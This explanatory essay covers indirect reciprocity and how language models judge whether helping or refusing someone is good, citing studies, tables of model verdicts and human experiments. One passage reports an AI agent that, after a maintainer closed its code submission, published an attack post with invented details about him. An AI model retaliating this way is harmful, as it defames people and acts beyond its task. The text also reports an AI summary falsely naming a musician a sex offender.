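# AI systems as judges of conduct and their effect on human cooperation

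## How can rules for judging others keep people cooperating?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because people help those known to have behaved well towards others. A woman who helps a stranger may never meet him again, but someone who hears what she did may help her because of it. For this to work, a community needs a rule for deciding which acts earn a good reputation and a way to share those judgments. AI systems now play a part in both. People ask chatbots what to think of someone's behaviour, and they look one another up through search engines that put an AI-written summary at the top of the page.

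In December 2025, the council of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI-generated summary in Google's search results falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The reporter Rosemary Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, adds that MacIsaac had offered to headline the concert to support the community in its dispute with the provincial government over the community's rights.

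The council apologised once it learned of the mistake, but MacIsaac did not want to set a new date right away because he doubted a correction could reach as many people within a week as the false version had. Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and that a notice of 29 July ended the suit.

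The council's decision was understandable, since most people would have wanted it to cancel the concert if the summary had been accurate. A reputation without consequences would give nobody a reason to behave well. A simpler exchange than a concert helps show when such refusals sustain cooperation and when they erode it.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor can cooperate (C) by paying a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or defect (D) by refusing. If b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating leaves the donor 1 poorer and the recipient 5 richer, a joint gain of 4. Defecting leaves both where they were, so the donor does better by defecting if the two never meet again and nobody else finds out.

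Each person still does better by refusing when both choose at once. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* sets out the payoffs for that version. With the same numbers, two helpers get 4 each and two refusers get nothing, while a refuser who meets a helper gets 5 and leaves the helper with −1. Refusing therefore brings 5 instead of 4 if the other person helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the other person refuses. Either way the refuser is better off by the cost saved, so two people who both reason correctly get nothing when they could have had 4 each.

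When people expect to meet again, direct reciprocity can keep them cooperating. A person who will need a neighbour's help next week has reason to help that neighbour today. Indirect reciprocity works without a second meeting. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (2005) describes it as "I help you and somebody else helps me". *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that direct reciprocity needs only what each person remembers of past dealings with a partner, whereas indirect reciprocity builds on the collective memory of a group. Because the group remembers, refusing to help can leave a donor worse off. She still saves 1, but she loses 5 if the next potential helper has heard about the refusal and turns away.

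### Strategies and accidents

Most models discussed here contain three kinds of player. Unconditional cooperators always help, unconditional defectors never help, and discriminators help only recipients they consider good. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well, so a strategy spreads when it earns more than the others.

Suppose everyone is a discriminator with a good reputation, and everyone gives once and receives once in each round. Each player earns 5 − 1 = 4 a round. If one unconditional defector joins, nobody helps him once the others know he defects. He then earns 0 while they go on earning 4, so nobody has any reason to copy him.

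Unconditional cooperators are a subtler threat. While everyone is good, they behave exactly as discriminators do and earn the same 4, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. But they also give to defectors. A rare defector receives 5 whenever his donor is an unconditional cooperator and nothing when it is a discriminator, so on average he earns 5 times the unconditional cooperators' share of the population. Once that share passes 80 per cent (in general, 1 − c/b), he earns more than 4 and defection begins to spread. Cooperation therefore lasts only if enough people keep refusing to give to defectors.

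This calculation assumes that a discriminator who refuses to cooperate with a defector keeps her good reputation. Whether she does depends on the judgement rule.

It also leaves out two kinds of accident that the models allow for. A donor who means to help may fail because the money does not arrive or she forgets. An observer may also record the wrong reputation, as happened to MacIsaac. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models as judges of donation games, sets the probability of each at 1 in 100. At that rate, a donor who means to help a good recipient is judged good if she helps and the observer records this correctly (0.99 × 0.99), or if she fails to help and the observer mistakenly records a good reputation (0.01 × 0.01), for a total probability of 0.9802. Among 100 people who each mean to help someone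 good once a round, about two therefore get an undeserved bad reputation every round.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation in groups and finds that accidental refusals and mistaken bad verdicts have very similar effects, because an accidental refusal hurts cooperation mainly through the bad reputation that follows it. A mistaken good verdict instead raises the general level of reputation but makes defectors harder to identify. A usable rule must therefore let people who lost their good reputation by accident regain it, while requiring real defectors to earn theirs back.

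### Four rules and one refusal

A judgement rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Researchers usually call this rule a social norm, but some use that term for a combination of two rules. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, for instance, defines a norm as an assessment rule, which determines how people acquire reputations, together with an action rule, which determines how they should behave. The judgement rule is the assessment rule. "Discriminator" describes a way of behaving, so it belongs under the action rule.

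Four numbers are enough to write such a rule down:

d = (d_GC, d_GD, d_BC, d_BD)

Each entry is the probability that the donor receives a good verdict. The first letter gives the recipient's reputation, good (G) or bad (B), and the second gives the donor's action. For example, d_GD is the probability of a good verdict for a donor who refused to help a good recipient, and d_BD is the probability for one who refused to help a bad recipient. An entry of 1 means the verdict is always good, 0 means it is always bad, and 0.5 means either is equally likely. Earlier models mostly used only ones and zeros. Pires and colleagues allowed fractions so they could enter the average verdicts of a language model, whose answers may change with the wording of the question.

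Sixteen rules are possible using only ones and zeros. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, concentrate on four that earlier work had found able to sustain cooperation. All four begin with 1, 0, meaning that helping a good person is good and refusing a good person is bad. They differ in how they judge helping or refusing a bad person, and together they cover all four possible combinations of those two judgments.

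- Image scoring, (1, 0, 1, 0): helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is.
- Simple standing, (1, 0, 1, 1): only refusing a good recipient is bad.
- Shunning, (1, 0, 0, 0): only helping a good recipient is good.
- Stern judging, (1, 0, 0, 1): helping good recipients and refusing bad ones is good, and the opposite acts are bad.

If Ben has a bad reputation and Ana refuses his request for help, her new reputation is the last entry, d_BD. Had she helped him, it would have been the third entry, d_BC.

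| Rule | Ana refuses Ben | Ana helps Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad |

Ana refused to help Ben, who has a bad reputation. Under image scoring, his reputation is irrelevant, so her refusal makes her bad. Under simple standing, his reputation excuses her refusal, and she would also have kept her good reputation by helping him. Under stern judging, she was right to refuse, and helping him would have counted against her. Under shunning, she would have lost her good reputation whether she helped or refused, and she can recover it only by helping someone good later.

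Ana's reputation also affects the people she meets next. Suppose she needs help from Carla, a discriminator. Under simple standing or stern judging, Carla sees a good recipient, helps her, and is good herself. Under image scoring, Carla sees a bad recipient and refuses, which makes Carla bad too, and the next discriminator who meets Carla is in the same position. The same happens under shunning, except that Carla would become bad even if she helped Ana. One bad reputation can spread a long way like this. Ana's refusal to help Ben because of his bad reputation is called a justified defection, and the rules differ in whether they count it as justified.

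Under all four rules, the only information available about Ben is his recorded reputation, which may be wrong. If his bad name is a clerical error, simple standing and stern judging still clear Ana for refusing him. Stern judging also condemns anyone who helps him, even someone who knows the truth. The Sipekne'katik council was in roughly Ana's position. Its refusal was justified by the summary it had read, but MacIsaac's actual conduct showed that it had turned away a good man. A rule that excuses justified defection depends more heavily on the quality of the record than image scoring does, because image scoring ignores the recipient's record.

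### From image scoring to the leading eight

The modern theory starts with Nowak and Sigmund (1998). *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if no two individuals ever meet twice. Each individual's score went up with each act of help and down with each refusal. The good-or-bad version above is a later simplification. The paper also showed that, for selection to favour such helping, the probability q of knowing the recipient's image must exceed c/b. If players give strangers the benefit of the doubt, refusing saves c now but loses b later with probability q, so helping is better when qb is larger than c. With b = 5 and c = 1, the next potential helper must know one's record more than one time in five.

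However, image scoring penalizes players who refuse to help defectors. If Ana refuses to help Ben, she saves 1 but loses the next person's help, worth 5. A player who looks after her own interests will therefore help Ben and every other defector. Unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators whenever there are bad recipients, so their share rises towards the level at which defectors thrive. In simulations by critics of the 1998 model, selection eliminated image scoring unless helpers gave up very little or chance played a very large part in which strategies spread.

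The critics favoured the older idea of good standing, in which people lose standing for refusing to help only if the person they refused deserved help. Under its plainest form, simple standing, Ana saves 1 by refusing Ben and keeps her claim to the 5, so discriminators earn 1 more than unconditional cooperators each time they meet a bad recipient. In the simulations, standing usually beat image scoring. It could also be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everybody follows it, a few people who try another strategy earn less and their strategy dies out.

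Simple standing requires more information than image scoring. An observer who uses image scoring only needs to see what Ana did. An observer who uses simple standing must also know Ben's reputation at the time, so two observers who disagree about Ben may also disagree about Ana. Wei and colleagues explain that theorists rank rules by how much information they require: first-order rules use only the donor's action, second-order rules add the recipient's reputation, and third-order rules add the donor's own reputation before the act.

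In the mid-2000s the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched the third-order rules. With two possible reputations for the donor, two for the recipient and two actions, there are eight situations to judge and so 2⁸ = 256 judgement rules. They combined each rule with every way of acting on the two reputations. Eight combinations, now called the leading eight, stood out. They reach full cooperation as errors become rare, and they are stable when errors are rare but present, because a player who departs from the prescribed behaviour earns strictly less.

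These eight rules agree on five of the eight situations. Helping a good recipient earns the donor a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whether the donor was good or bad before. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three situations can be judged either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The five shared judgments let someone who lost a good reputation by accident recover it the next time they help a good person, prevent defectors from keeping a good reputation while refusing good people, and let good donors refuse defectors without losing their own.

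Ana's refusal is the fifth of these situations, provided that she was in good standing when Ben approached her. Simple standing and stern judging pass the test and are both among the eight, while image scoring and shunning fail it. The rules that fail may still be useful, because the result depends on assumptions, chiefly that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When opinions are private, the ranking of the rules changes.

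Wei and colleagues asked what happens to the principle when people cooperate in groups. In their game, each member may contribute 1 to a pot, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally among all members. Observers judge each member by taking the others' reputations into account. With three players and R = 2, they found 656 stable pairs of a judgement rule and a cooperative strategy. As R fell, contributing became less worthwhile and most of these pairs stopped being stable. At R = 1.1 only 128 remained, and all of them followed one maxim: "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good member contributes if all the others are good and withholds if exactly one is bad, and observers do not blame her for withholding. For a group of two, the maxim again yields the leading eight.

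The strictness creates a risk that is absent from the two-person game. With two players, reputations settle at the same level wherever they start, and a population in which nearly everyone has a bad reputation can recover through occasional lucky errors. With more players, 12 of the 128 pairs have a tipping point. If too few people start with good reputations, reputations decline until almost everyone's is bad, and they stay there. This result assumes an idealised infinite population, but it suggests that a rule that maintains cooperation may not be able to restore it.

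### Where an AI system comes in

An AI system can take part in this process by advising the observers, keeping the record, or being one of the players. An AI judge is any such system whose assessment of a person's conduct serves as or shapes that person's reputation.

If an onlooker who saw Ana refuse Ben is unsure how to judge her, she might ask a chatbot. If she accepts its answer, the chatbot's rule replaces her own for that verdict. Pires and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which everyone consults the same language model and fully adopts its opinion, so the four numbers that describe the model's verdicts also describe the whole population's. This is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that researchers have hardly tested whether people follow such advice when they judge acts of cooperation. If a system always gives a bad verdict for d_BD, discriminators lose the excuse they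 rely on in the eyes of everyone who accepts its verdicts.

A record keeper can do harm without having any view on right and wrong. Google's summary of MacIsaac attributed offences to the wrong man, but it applied no new standard of conduct, since nearly everyone agrees that those offences are bad. In the models, this would be an error of assessment. An individual observer's mistake changes one person's opinion, and others may know better, but when many people rely on one record, they all acquire the same mistake. In Pires and Santos's model, artificial agents share a reputation database, so if they misremember someone, they all do so at once. Sharing the database also prevents them from disagreeing, which is the appeal of a common record.

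An AI agent that takes part in cooperation gives help, asks for it, and may judge those it deals with. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh described a case that involved all three in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and mixed facts from his record as a contributor with invented details. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told the agent to write the attack, though he did not know who was running it. This account comes from Shambaugh, who was the target of the post.

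In donation game terms, the agent was a recipient that had been refused, and it then acted as an observer and judged the donor. Its judgment was close to image scoring, since it treated the refusal as the offence and gave no weight to the project's reason for it. Shambaugh expected a human reader who found the post to ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure about software, and wondered what would happen if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his job application and it found the post.

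## What judgement rules do language models apply, and do people judge the same way?

Researchers can find out which rule a language model applies by describing donors to it, asking for a verdict on each, and averaging its verdicts over many donors. Pires and colleagues did this with 21 models from nine developers. The models of known size ranged from 3.8 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

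### How 43,200 stories become four numbers

Each prompt is a short story followed by a question and an instruction to answer only "good" or "bad". A prompt about Ana and Ben would read roughly like this: "You know two people, Ana and Ben. When you last saw Ben deal with someone, you thought he was bad. Ben now asks Ana for some money, and Ana decides not to help him. What is your opinion of Ana?"

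Ben can be good or bad and Ana can help or refuse, which gives one kind of story for each of the four entries of d. Pires and colleagues varied everything else so that the result would not depend on one phrasing. They wrote five templates, which differ in more than style. One calls the recipient a good or bad person, while another only calls the recipient's last action good or bad. They took the names of donor and recipient from a list of sixteen, half male and half female, with four each from Western countries, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa. They also used nine contexts, ranging from none to a recipient who needs money to eat. Sixteen names make 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs, so each entry is based on 240 × 5 × 9 = 10,800 stories, for a total of 43,200.

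Pires and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words, to zero so that others could reproduce the answers. A program then read the first paragraph of each answer and scored it 1 if it contained "good" but not "bad", 0 if it contained only "bad", and 0.5 if it said "neutral". It discarded the other answers. The average of the remaining scores is the entry in d.

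Each language model judged each story once, with randomness turned off, so an entry of 0.5 means that it approved of the donor in half the stories and disapproved in the other half, perhaps in a consistent pattern. The evolutionary model that uses these numbers, however, treats 0.5 as the probability of a good verdict in every case. This is reasonable for a community that sees the same mix of cases as the prompts, but it could be badly wrong for one where nearly all the requests are of a single kind.

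### Good recipients and bad ones

Almost all the models approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing to. For 19 of the 21, the approval rate for helping rounds to 100 per cent. Fifteen models approved of refusing a good person in under 6 per cent of stories, and another five did so in 14 to 25 per cent. The exception was Llama 2 7B, an early small model from Meta, which approved of 85 per cent of such refusals. It called almost everybody good, whatever they had done, so its judgements could not be used to identify defectors.

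Bad recipients divide the models. The table gives the share of good verdicts for nine of them.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.311 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 |
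| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 |
| Grok 2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

Ana's reputation after she turns Ben away depends mostly on which model the onlooker asks. Phi-3.5 Mini would condemn her in 97 out of 100 stories, while Llama 3.3 70B would approve of her in 83.

The first five models in the table approve of helping a bad person nearly every time. They differ in how often they approve of refusing to help one, which places them between image scoring (never) and simple standing (always). Ten other models judge helping in much the same way, so this is the usual pattern. Within most families, the later or larger model is closer to simple standing, so its judgement of a refusal depends more on who was refused. Approval of refusing a bad person rose from 0.311 in GPT-3.5 Turbo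 to 0.685 in GPT-4o, from 0.030 in Phi-3.5 Mini to 0.529 in Phi-4, and from 0.300 in DeepSeek V3 to 0.684 in DeepSeek R1.

The data are not enough to tell whether age or size explains this, because most families include only two models. The two Qwen models belong to one generation and differ in size, and the larger excuses somewhat more refusals (0.302 against 0.206). The version of Mistral Small in the study is newer than that of Mistral Large but closer to image scoring. Both cases suggest that size matters more than date. But the two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters and still differ widely.

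Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and even it approved of about one in four donors who helped a bad person. Gemma 2 27B condemned almost every donor who refused to help and more than half of those who helped a bad person, which Pires and colleagues describe as a mixture of shunning and image scoring. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no recognisable rule when the recipient was bad.

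Models from the same developer can also apply different rules. Gemma 2 9B excused half of refusals to cooperate with bad people, while the larger Gemma 2 model excused under 1 per cent. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with similar ethical aims, but one approved of refusals like Ana's more than four times as often as the other.

### Names and stakes

Changing only the names in a story could move an entry by almost 10 per cent, averaged over all the models. A woman who refused to help a man was more likely than average to keep a good reputation, and a man who refused to help a woman was less likely. The verdicts stayed near the average when donor and recipient had the same gender. Names from different regions also shifted the results, most of all when donor and recipient seemed to come from different parts of the world. The theory doesn't account for these effects,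 because a rule in the sense of d depends only on the act and the recipient's reputation. A judge with such a bias in effect applies slightly different rules depending on the names.

The context of the request mattered much more. The models were almost 40 per cent less likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad person when the story described a concrete need and stated the costs, as with the man who needs money to eat, than when it mentioned help only vaguely. Most people would also think worse of someone who lets a man go hungry than of someone who will not help with "a problem".

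Only the stories that spell out costs and benefits match the donation game, but the vaguer ones also count towards the average d. Pires and colleagues then apply the published entries to the donation game, where they probably overstate how often these models would excuse a refusal.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave similar verdicts when names and contexts changed, while the verdicts of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied considerably. The model closest to stern judging was also one of the least consistent.

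### The missing verdicts

Three models often gave answers that the scoring program could not use. Llama 2 13B usually reached a verdict but then explained it. One answer called a man named Wei "bad" for not helping Mei and then discussed what makes a "good person", so the program found both words and rejected the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to judge on the grounds that the story contained too little information, and Phi-4 declined on the grounds that the assessment depends on one's ethical perspective.

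For both models, most of the missing verdicts were on stories in which the donor refused to help or the costs were not stated. The score of 0.621 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table therefore covers only the donor refusals it judged, and it is unknown how it would have judged the rest.

The scoring also oddly counts an answer of "neutral" as half a good verdict, but counts an answer that there is too little information to judge as nothing. An onlooker who asked about Ana would learn about the same thing from either answer, that the system would not call her good or bad. This difference in scoring matters because people, like the two models that abstain, also tend to withhold judgement.

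### Two newer models

All 21 models date from February 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the figures and the drift towards simple standing come from one generation of models. Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the three-player version of the game, where each player may pay into a common pot.

In their basic prompt, Wei and colleagues call the model an "assessment engine" and ask it whether a player's action is acceptable. They give it the cost of contributing, the factor that multiplies the pot, the player's reputation and the number of good players among the other two. The model replies with a 1 or a 0 and a reason of at most 15 words. With two possible reputations for the player, three combinations for the others and two actions, there are twelve situations to judge. The researchers gave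 each situation to both models 50 times. They called the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not suggest the answer.

Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring would. Had the drift continued, GPT-5 should have excused refusals at least as readily as GPT-4o, and it did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from free riders. (They also tried prompts with more guidance, which shifted the verdicts somewhat.)

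We can't safely infer that the trend has reversed, because the two tests differ in several ways that all push towards image scoring. The prompt always states what a player gives up by contributing and that the group gains from it, and explicit stakes had already made the older models harsher on refusals. The labels X and Y are neutral, but the description of X says the player will "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", so most readers would recognise X as the generous choice without seeing the word "cooperate".

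Withholding from a pot also hurts both of the other players, while turning Ben away hurts only Ben. If one of the two players is good and the other bad, the good one loses as well, which is a fair reason to disapprove. But the models still mostly disapproved when both were bad and that reason no longer applied.

The 50 repetitions were run at temperature zero, so they show only how stable a model's answer is when the wording stays the same. They don't show how the answer would change with different names or a different story, which the 10,800 stories per entry were meant to test. A fair test of the drift would give the newer models the older set of stories.

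### What people make of the same refusal

People agree with most of the models that helping is good, even when the recipient has a bad reputation. They are much less sure about refusing to help such a person, which researchers call justified defection. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, by Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, reports that people in experiments with scenarios from daily life rated these refusals as neither good nor bad and withheld their evaluation. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, researchers' account of their own later experiments, reports a similar result in an office setting. Most participants gave a near-neutral rating to an employee who refused to help a coworker with a bad reputation.

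Hitoshi Yamamoto has since led a larger study, *Direct experience overrides reputation in evaluations of defection in indirect reciprocity*, which adds the rater's own history with the person asking for a favour. According to Naked Science's *Люди не одобрили отказ от сотрудничества даже с человеком с плохой репутацией*, more than 2,500 volunteers in Japan read about neighbours or about colleagues on their way to a restaurant. One person asked another for a favour, and the other either did it or refused. The researchers varied the asker's reputation and whether the asker had earlier helped the participant or refused to.

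Participants approved of donors who helped, whoever the recipient was. When a donor refused, participants' own experience with the recipient affected their judgement more than the recipient's reputation did. They judged a donor who refused a well-regarded person less harshly if that person had once refused to help them, and they did not excuse a donor for refusing someone with a bad reputation who had helped them. Even when the recipient had a bad reputation and had refused to help the participant, the refusal was rated only as neutral. According to Centrum.cz's *O člověku mohou všichni mluvit dobře*, the researchers interpreted this as a reluctance to endorse punishment. The article also points out that participants only read stories and did not have to refuse anyone themselves, and that attitudes to retaliation may differ outside Japan.

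In the notation of the models, people have a d_BC close to 1 and a d_BD somewhere in the middle. Phi-4, Grok 2 and Gemma 2 9B also have a d_BD of about 0.5, but these language models approve of Ana in some cases and condemn her in others, whereas people withhold judgement. If someone who withholds judgement keeps their earlier opinion of Ana, she keeps a good reputation she already had, but under a model that splits its verdicts evenly she loses it half the time. The answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 that the scoring program discarded may well be the closest match to the human response.

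The neutral ratings are also a problem for the theory. Yamamoto and colleagues note that cooperation theoretically requires rules that call justified defection good, and people do not seem to have such a rule. People's behaviour differs from their ratings, however. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) studied whom people chose to help. Participants were generally more likely to help someone who had refused to help a selfish person than someone who had refused to help a helpful one. Many looked only at whether the recipient had helped in the past, but a substantial fraction consistently considered whom the recipient had refused.

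The two findings are compatible. A participant may be unwilling to praise Ana and still prefer her to someone who turned away a decent person, and that preference is enough to guide whom they help. If so, ratings on a scale from bad to good understate how well people's judgements support cooperation. The same caution applies to language models, since nearly everything known about their rules comes from asking them for ratings.

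Yamamoto's larger study also points to the role of personal experience, which an AI judge usually lacks. Carla may know Ben because he once lent her his car, and that will affect how she judges Ana. A chatbot advising Carla knows only Ben's reputation or what she tells it. Even if it applied exactly the same rule as people do, it would then reach verdicts that people who know Ben would not share.

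### What should happen to the offender?

A bad reputation matters because of what other people do about it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models expect the same reactions that people expect. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations taken from a collection of situations on Reddit. They asked 871 people to rate three situations each, saying how an observer would and should respond if the offender were a close friend or relative, an acquaintance, or a stranger. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender, telling an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating.

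Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller models with open weights. All are newer than the models Pires and colleagues used.

The raters often expected people to do nothing. This made up 22 per cent of expected responses for close ties, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35 per cent for close ties to 12.5 per cent for acquaintances and 8 per cent for strangers, which suggests that the raters thought people had more right to confront those they were close to.

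The models expected more action, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The open models overestimated gossip about acquaintances by up to 66 per cent. Most models shifted towards inaction for strangers, but they were still worst at predicting what strangers would do. People expected gossip but did not approve of it. When asked what an observer *should* do, they preferred restraint, while the models switched from gossip to open confrontation.

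Harsher judgements of the offence only partly explain this harshness. The three open models rated the acts as more wrong than people did, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings close to the human ones, and Claude 4.5 Opus gave lower ratings. The gap arises in the step from judging an act to punishing it. Among people, the probability of a sanction rose gradually with the strength of the observer's feelings. In several of the models, a sanction was already almost certain at moderate strength, as if disapproval led almost automatically to punishment.

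Wrongly predicting how people will respond to someone's conduct matters for indirect reciprocity, because gossip spreads reputations and avoidance is one way a bad reputation harms its owner. If a woman asks a chatbot how her colleagues will take her refusal to cover someone's shift, it may tell her that they will gossip about her, when many of them would do nothing. Rai and colleagues worry that people who hear this often enough will believe their communities are more punitive than they are.

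The size of the gap is uncertain. The raters were predicting reactions, and people are known to overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so the models may be even further from real behaviour than from the ratings. Rai and colleagues also covered only American norms and did not test other wordings of the prompt. They expect rewording to make little difference, but this needs testing, given how much the context of a request changed the verdicts on refusals.

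Wei and colleagues called their models too forgiving, and Rai and colleagues call theirs too punitive, but both descriptions may reflect the same tendency. Image scoring condemns anyone who withholds help from Ben, which makes it lenient towards him and hard on Ana. In both studies, the models readily disapprove of the person whose act is being judged and make little allowance for the circumstances, which are Ben's history in one study and an observer's relationship to the offender in the other. This could explain why the same kind of system looks soft in one test and severe in another, but it is only a conjecture, since the studies used different models and asked different questions.

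### Trusting a person

The verdicts so far concern single acts, but lenders, employers and parents looking for a babysitter judge the whole person to decide what to entrust to them. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compares models with people on such decisions. A GlobeNewswire press release (2026) reports that the study included more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models and about a thousand human participants. The tasks included deciding how much to lend to a small business owner, how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, how to rate a boss and how much to give to a charity's founder.

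The descriptions of these people varied in competence, integrity and benevolence (how able, honest and kind they seemed). Models and participants both responded to the differences, and in most of the tasks both gave more to people with greater competence and integrity. Most models also favoured benevolence, while the participants relied on it much less than on the other two qualities. In the loan and donation tasks, some models counted benevolence against a person after allowing for competence and integrity.

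Participants who thought someone was competent tended to think that person was kind and honest too, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models assessed the three qualities more separately and added them up, so a simple linear formula accounts for much of what they decided.

The theory of indirect reciprocity gives everyone a single label, good or bad. This comparison suggests that the simplification fits human judges better than it fits models. A person influenced by the halo effect has something like one overall opinion of someone, while a model may have several, and which one it uses can depend on whether the question is about money or about children.

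Demographic details changed the models' decisions even when the rest of the description was identical. Older people often did better, though in some cases they did worse. Religion mattered most where money was at stake, and gender mattered for certain models and tasks. Dover says that the models' biases can be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. Names had a similar effect on the verdicts about donors, but here the result is a sum of money rather than a verdict. The models also disagreed with one another about the same person, as the 21 models did about Ana.

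### From a story to a system in use

How well a one-word verdict on a story predicts what an AI system will do in practice depends on how closely the system's task resembles the test. The resemblance would be close if a platform had a model read each report of a dispute and enter "good" or "bad" in a member's file. Like the 21 models, that system would receive a short account and an instruction to choose between two words, so its designers would have good reason to run the same kind of test on it with their own cases. A model that scores loan applications is similarly close to Lerman and Dover's tasks.

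Advice in conversation is less like these tests. A chatbot that can write several paragraphs need not choose between good and bad, and the abstentions suggest that some models tend to avoid that choice. A user might read "it depends on what Ben did" as support for Ana or as polite criticism of her, so the rule that reaches the community depends partly on the user's interpretation.

The stories also state that Ben is bad, as something the model already believes. In real life somebody has to tell the model this, and often that will be Ana, who has an interest in the verdict. A model might excuse her more often because it is given only her side, or less often because it discounts what she says about Ben. The entries in d don't measure this, or what happens when the user argues with the verdict or when the company that runs the service has given the model instructions.

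The two numbers for good recipients seem the safest of the four to carry over. Nearly all the models agreed on them across sixteen names, nine contexts and five wordings, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same way in a different game. The number for refusing a bad person, on which justified defection depends, is the least safe. It ranged from almost 0 to above 0.8 between models and fell sharply when the recipient's need was plain, and some models declined to give it.

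## Do people adopt an AI system's judgement of others?

Pires and colleagues predict how much people will cooperate by assuming that every observer consults the same language model and accepts its verdict. If many people never consult the model, or reject its verdict, the rules that models apply affect cooperation less than predicted.

An AI system's judgements could affect how Carla treats Ana in three ways. Carla might ask a chatbot for advice about Ana, which she could ignore. A platform might turn a model's verdicts into scores and stop members with low scores from requesting help, whatever Carla thinks of them. Or Carla might talk to a chatbot about other people for years and come to judge as it does, even when she doesn't ask for its opinion.

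Nearly all the experiments below test advice. The best evidence on slow change is a single conversation with a follow-up two weeks later. None of the experiments tests an enforced score, although full adoption is most plausible there because the platform acts on the score whether or not anyone agrees with it. The open question is whether people would work around the score, for instance by helping Ana privately after the platform had blocked her.

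Even the experiments on AI advice mostly concern film trivia, trolley problems or the user's own quarrels. None of them tests whether people adopt an AI's verdict on someone who refused to help. In the closest one, people decide whether a stranger is lying.

### Accusing a stranger

That experiment comes from von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained an algorithm that told the two apart 67 per cent of the time. Another 2,040 people then read one statement each and decided whether to call it a lie. They earned £0.50 for a correct decision. If they accused the writer of lying, the writer was no longer guaranteed a bonus.

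Judges without the algorithm accused only 19 per cent of authors, although they knew that half the statements were lies. Judges who saw the algorithm's verdict without asking for it accused 30 per cent. If they had always followed it, they would have accused 64 per cent. Seeing the verdict therefore raised the accusation rate by about a quarter of the increase that full adoption would have produced.

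The average seems to combine judges who usually follow the algorithm with judges who ignore it. In another group, judges could buy the algorithm's verdict for £0.05, and 31 per cent did. When the algorithm labelled the statement a lie, 85 per cent of these buyers accused the author, compared with 40 per cent of the judges who were shown the verdict without asking for it. Presumably a similar share of the judges who were shown the verdict would have bought it. If they followed it as often as the buyers did, they account for about 27 of the 40 percentage points. The others must then have accused about 19 per cent of the authors whose statements the algorithm labelled lies, the same rate as judges who had no algorithm.

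This calculation assumes that paying for a verdict doesn't make people more willing to follow it. But the result fits the conclusion of von Schenk and colleagues that people who don't seek the verdict behave as before. The buyers were not just unusually suspicious people. When the researchers took requests and then withheld the verdict, those who had asked accused 28 per cent of authors and those who had not asked accused 21 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

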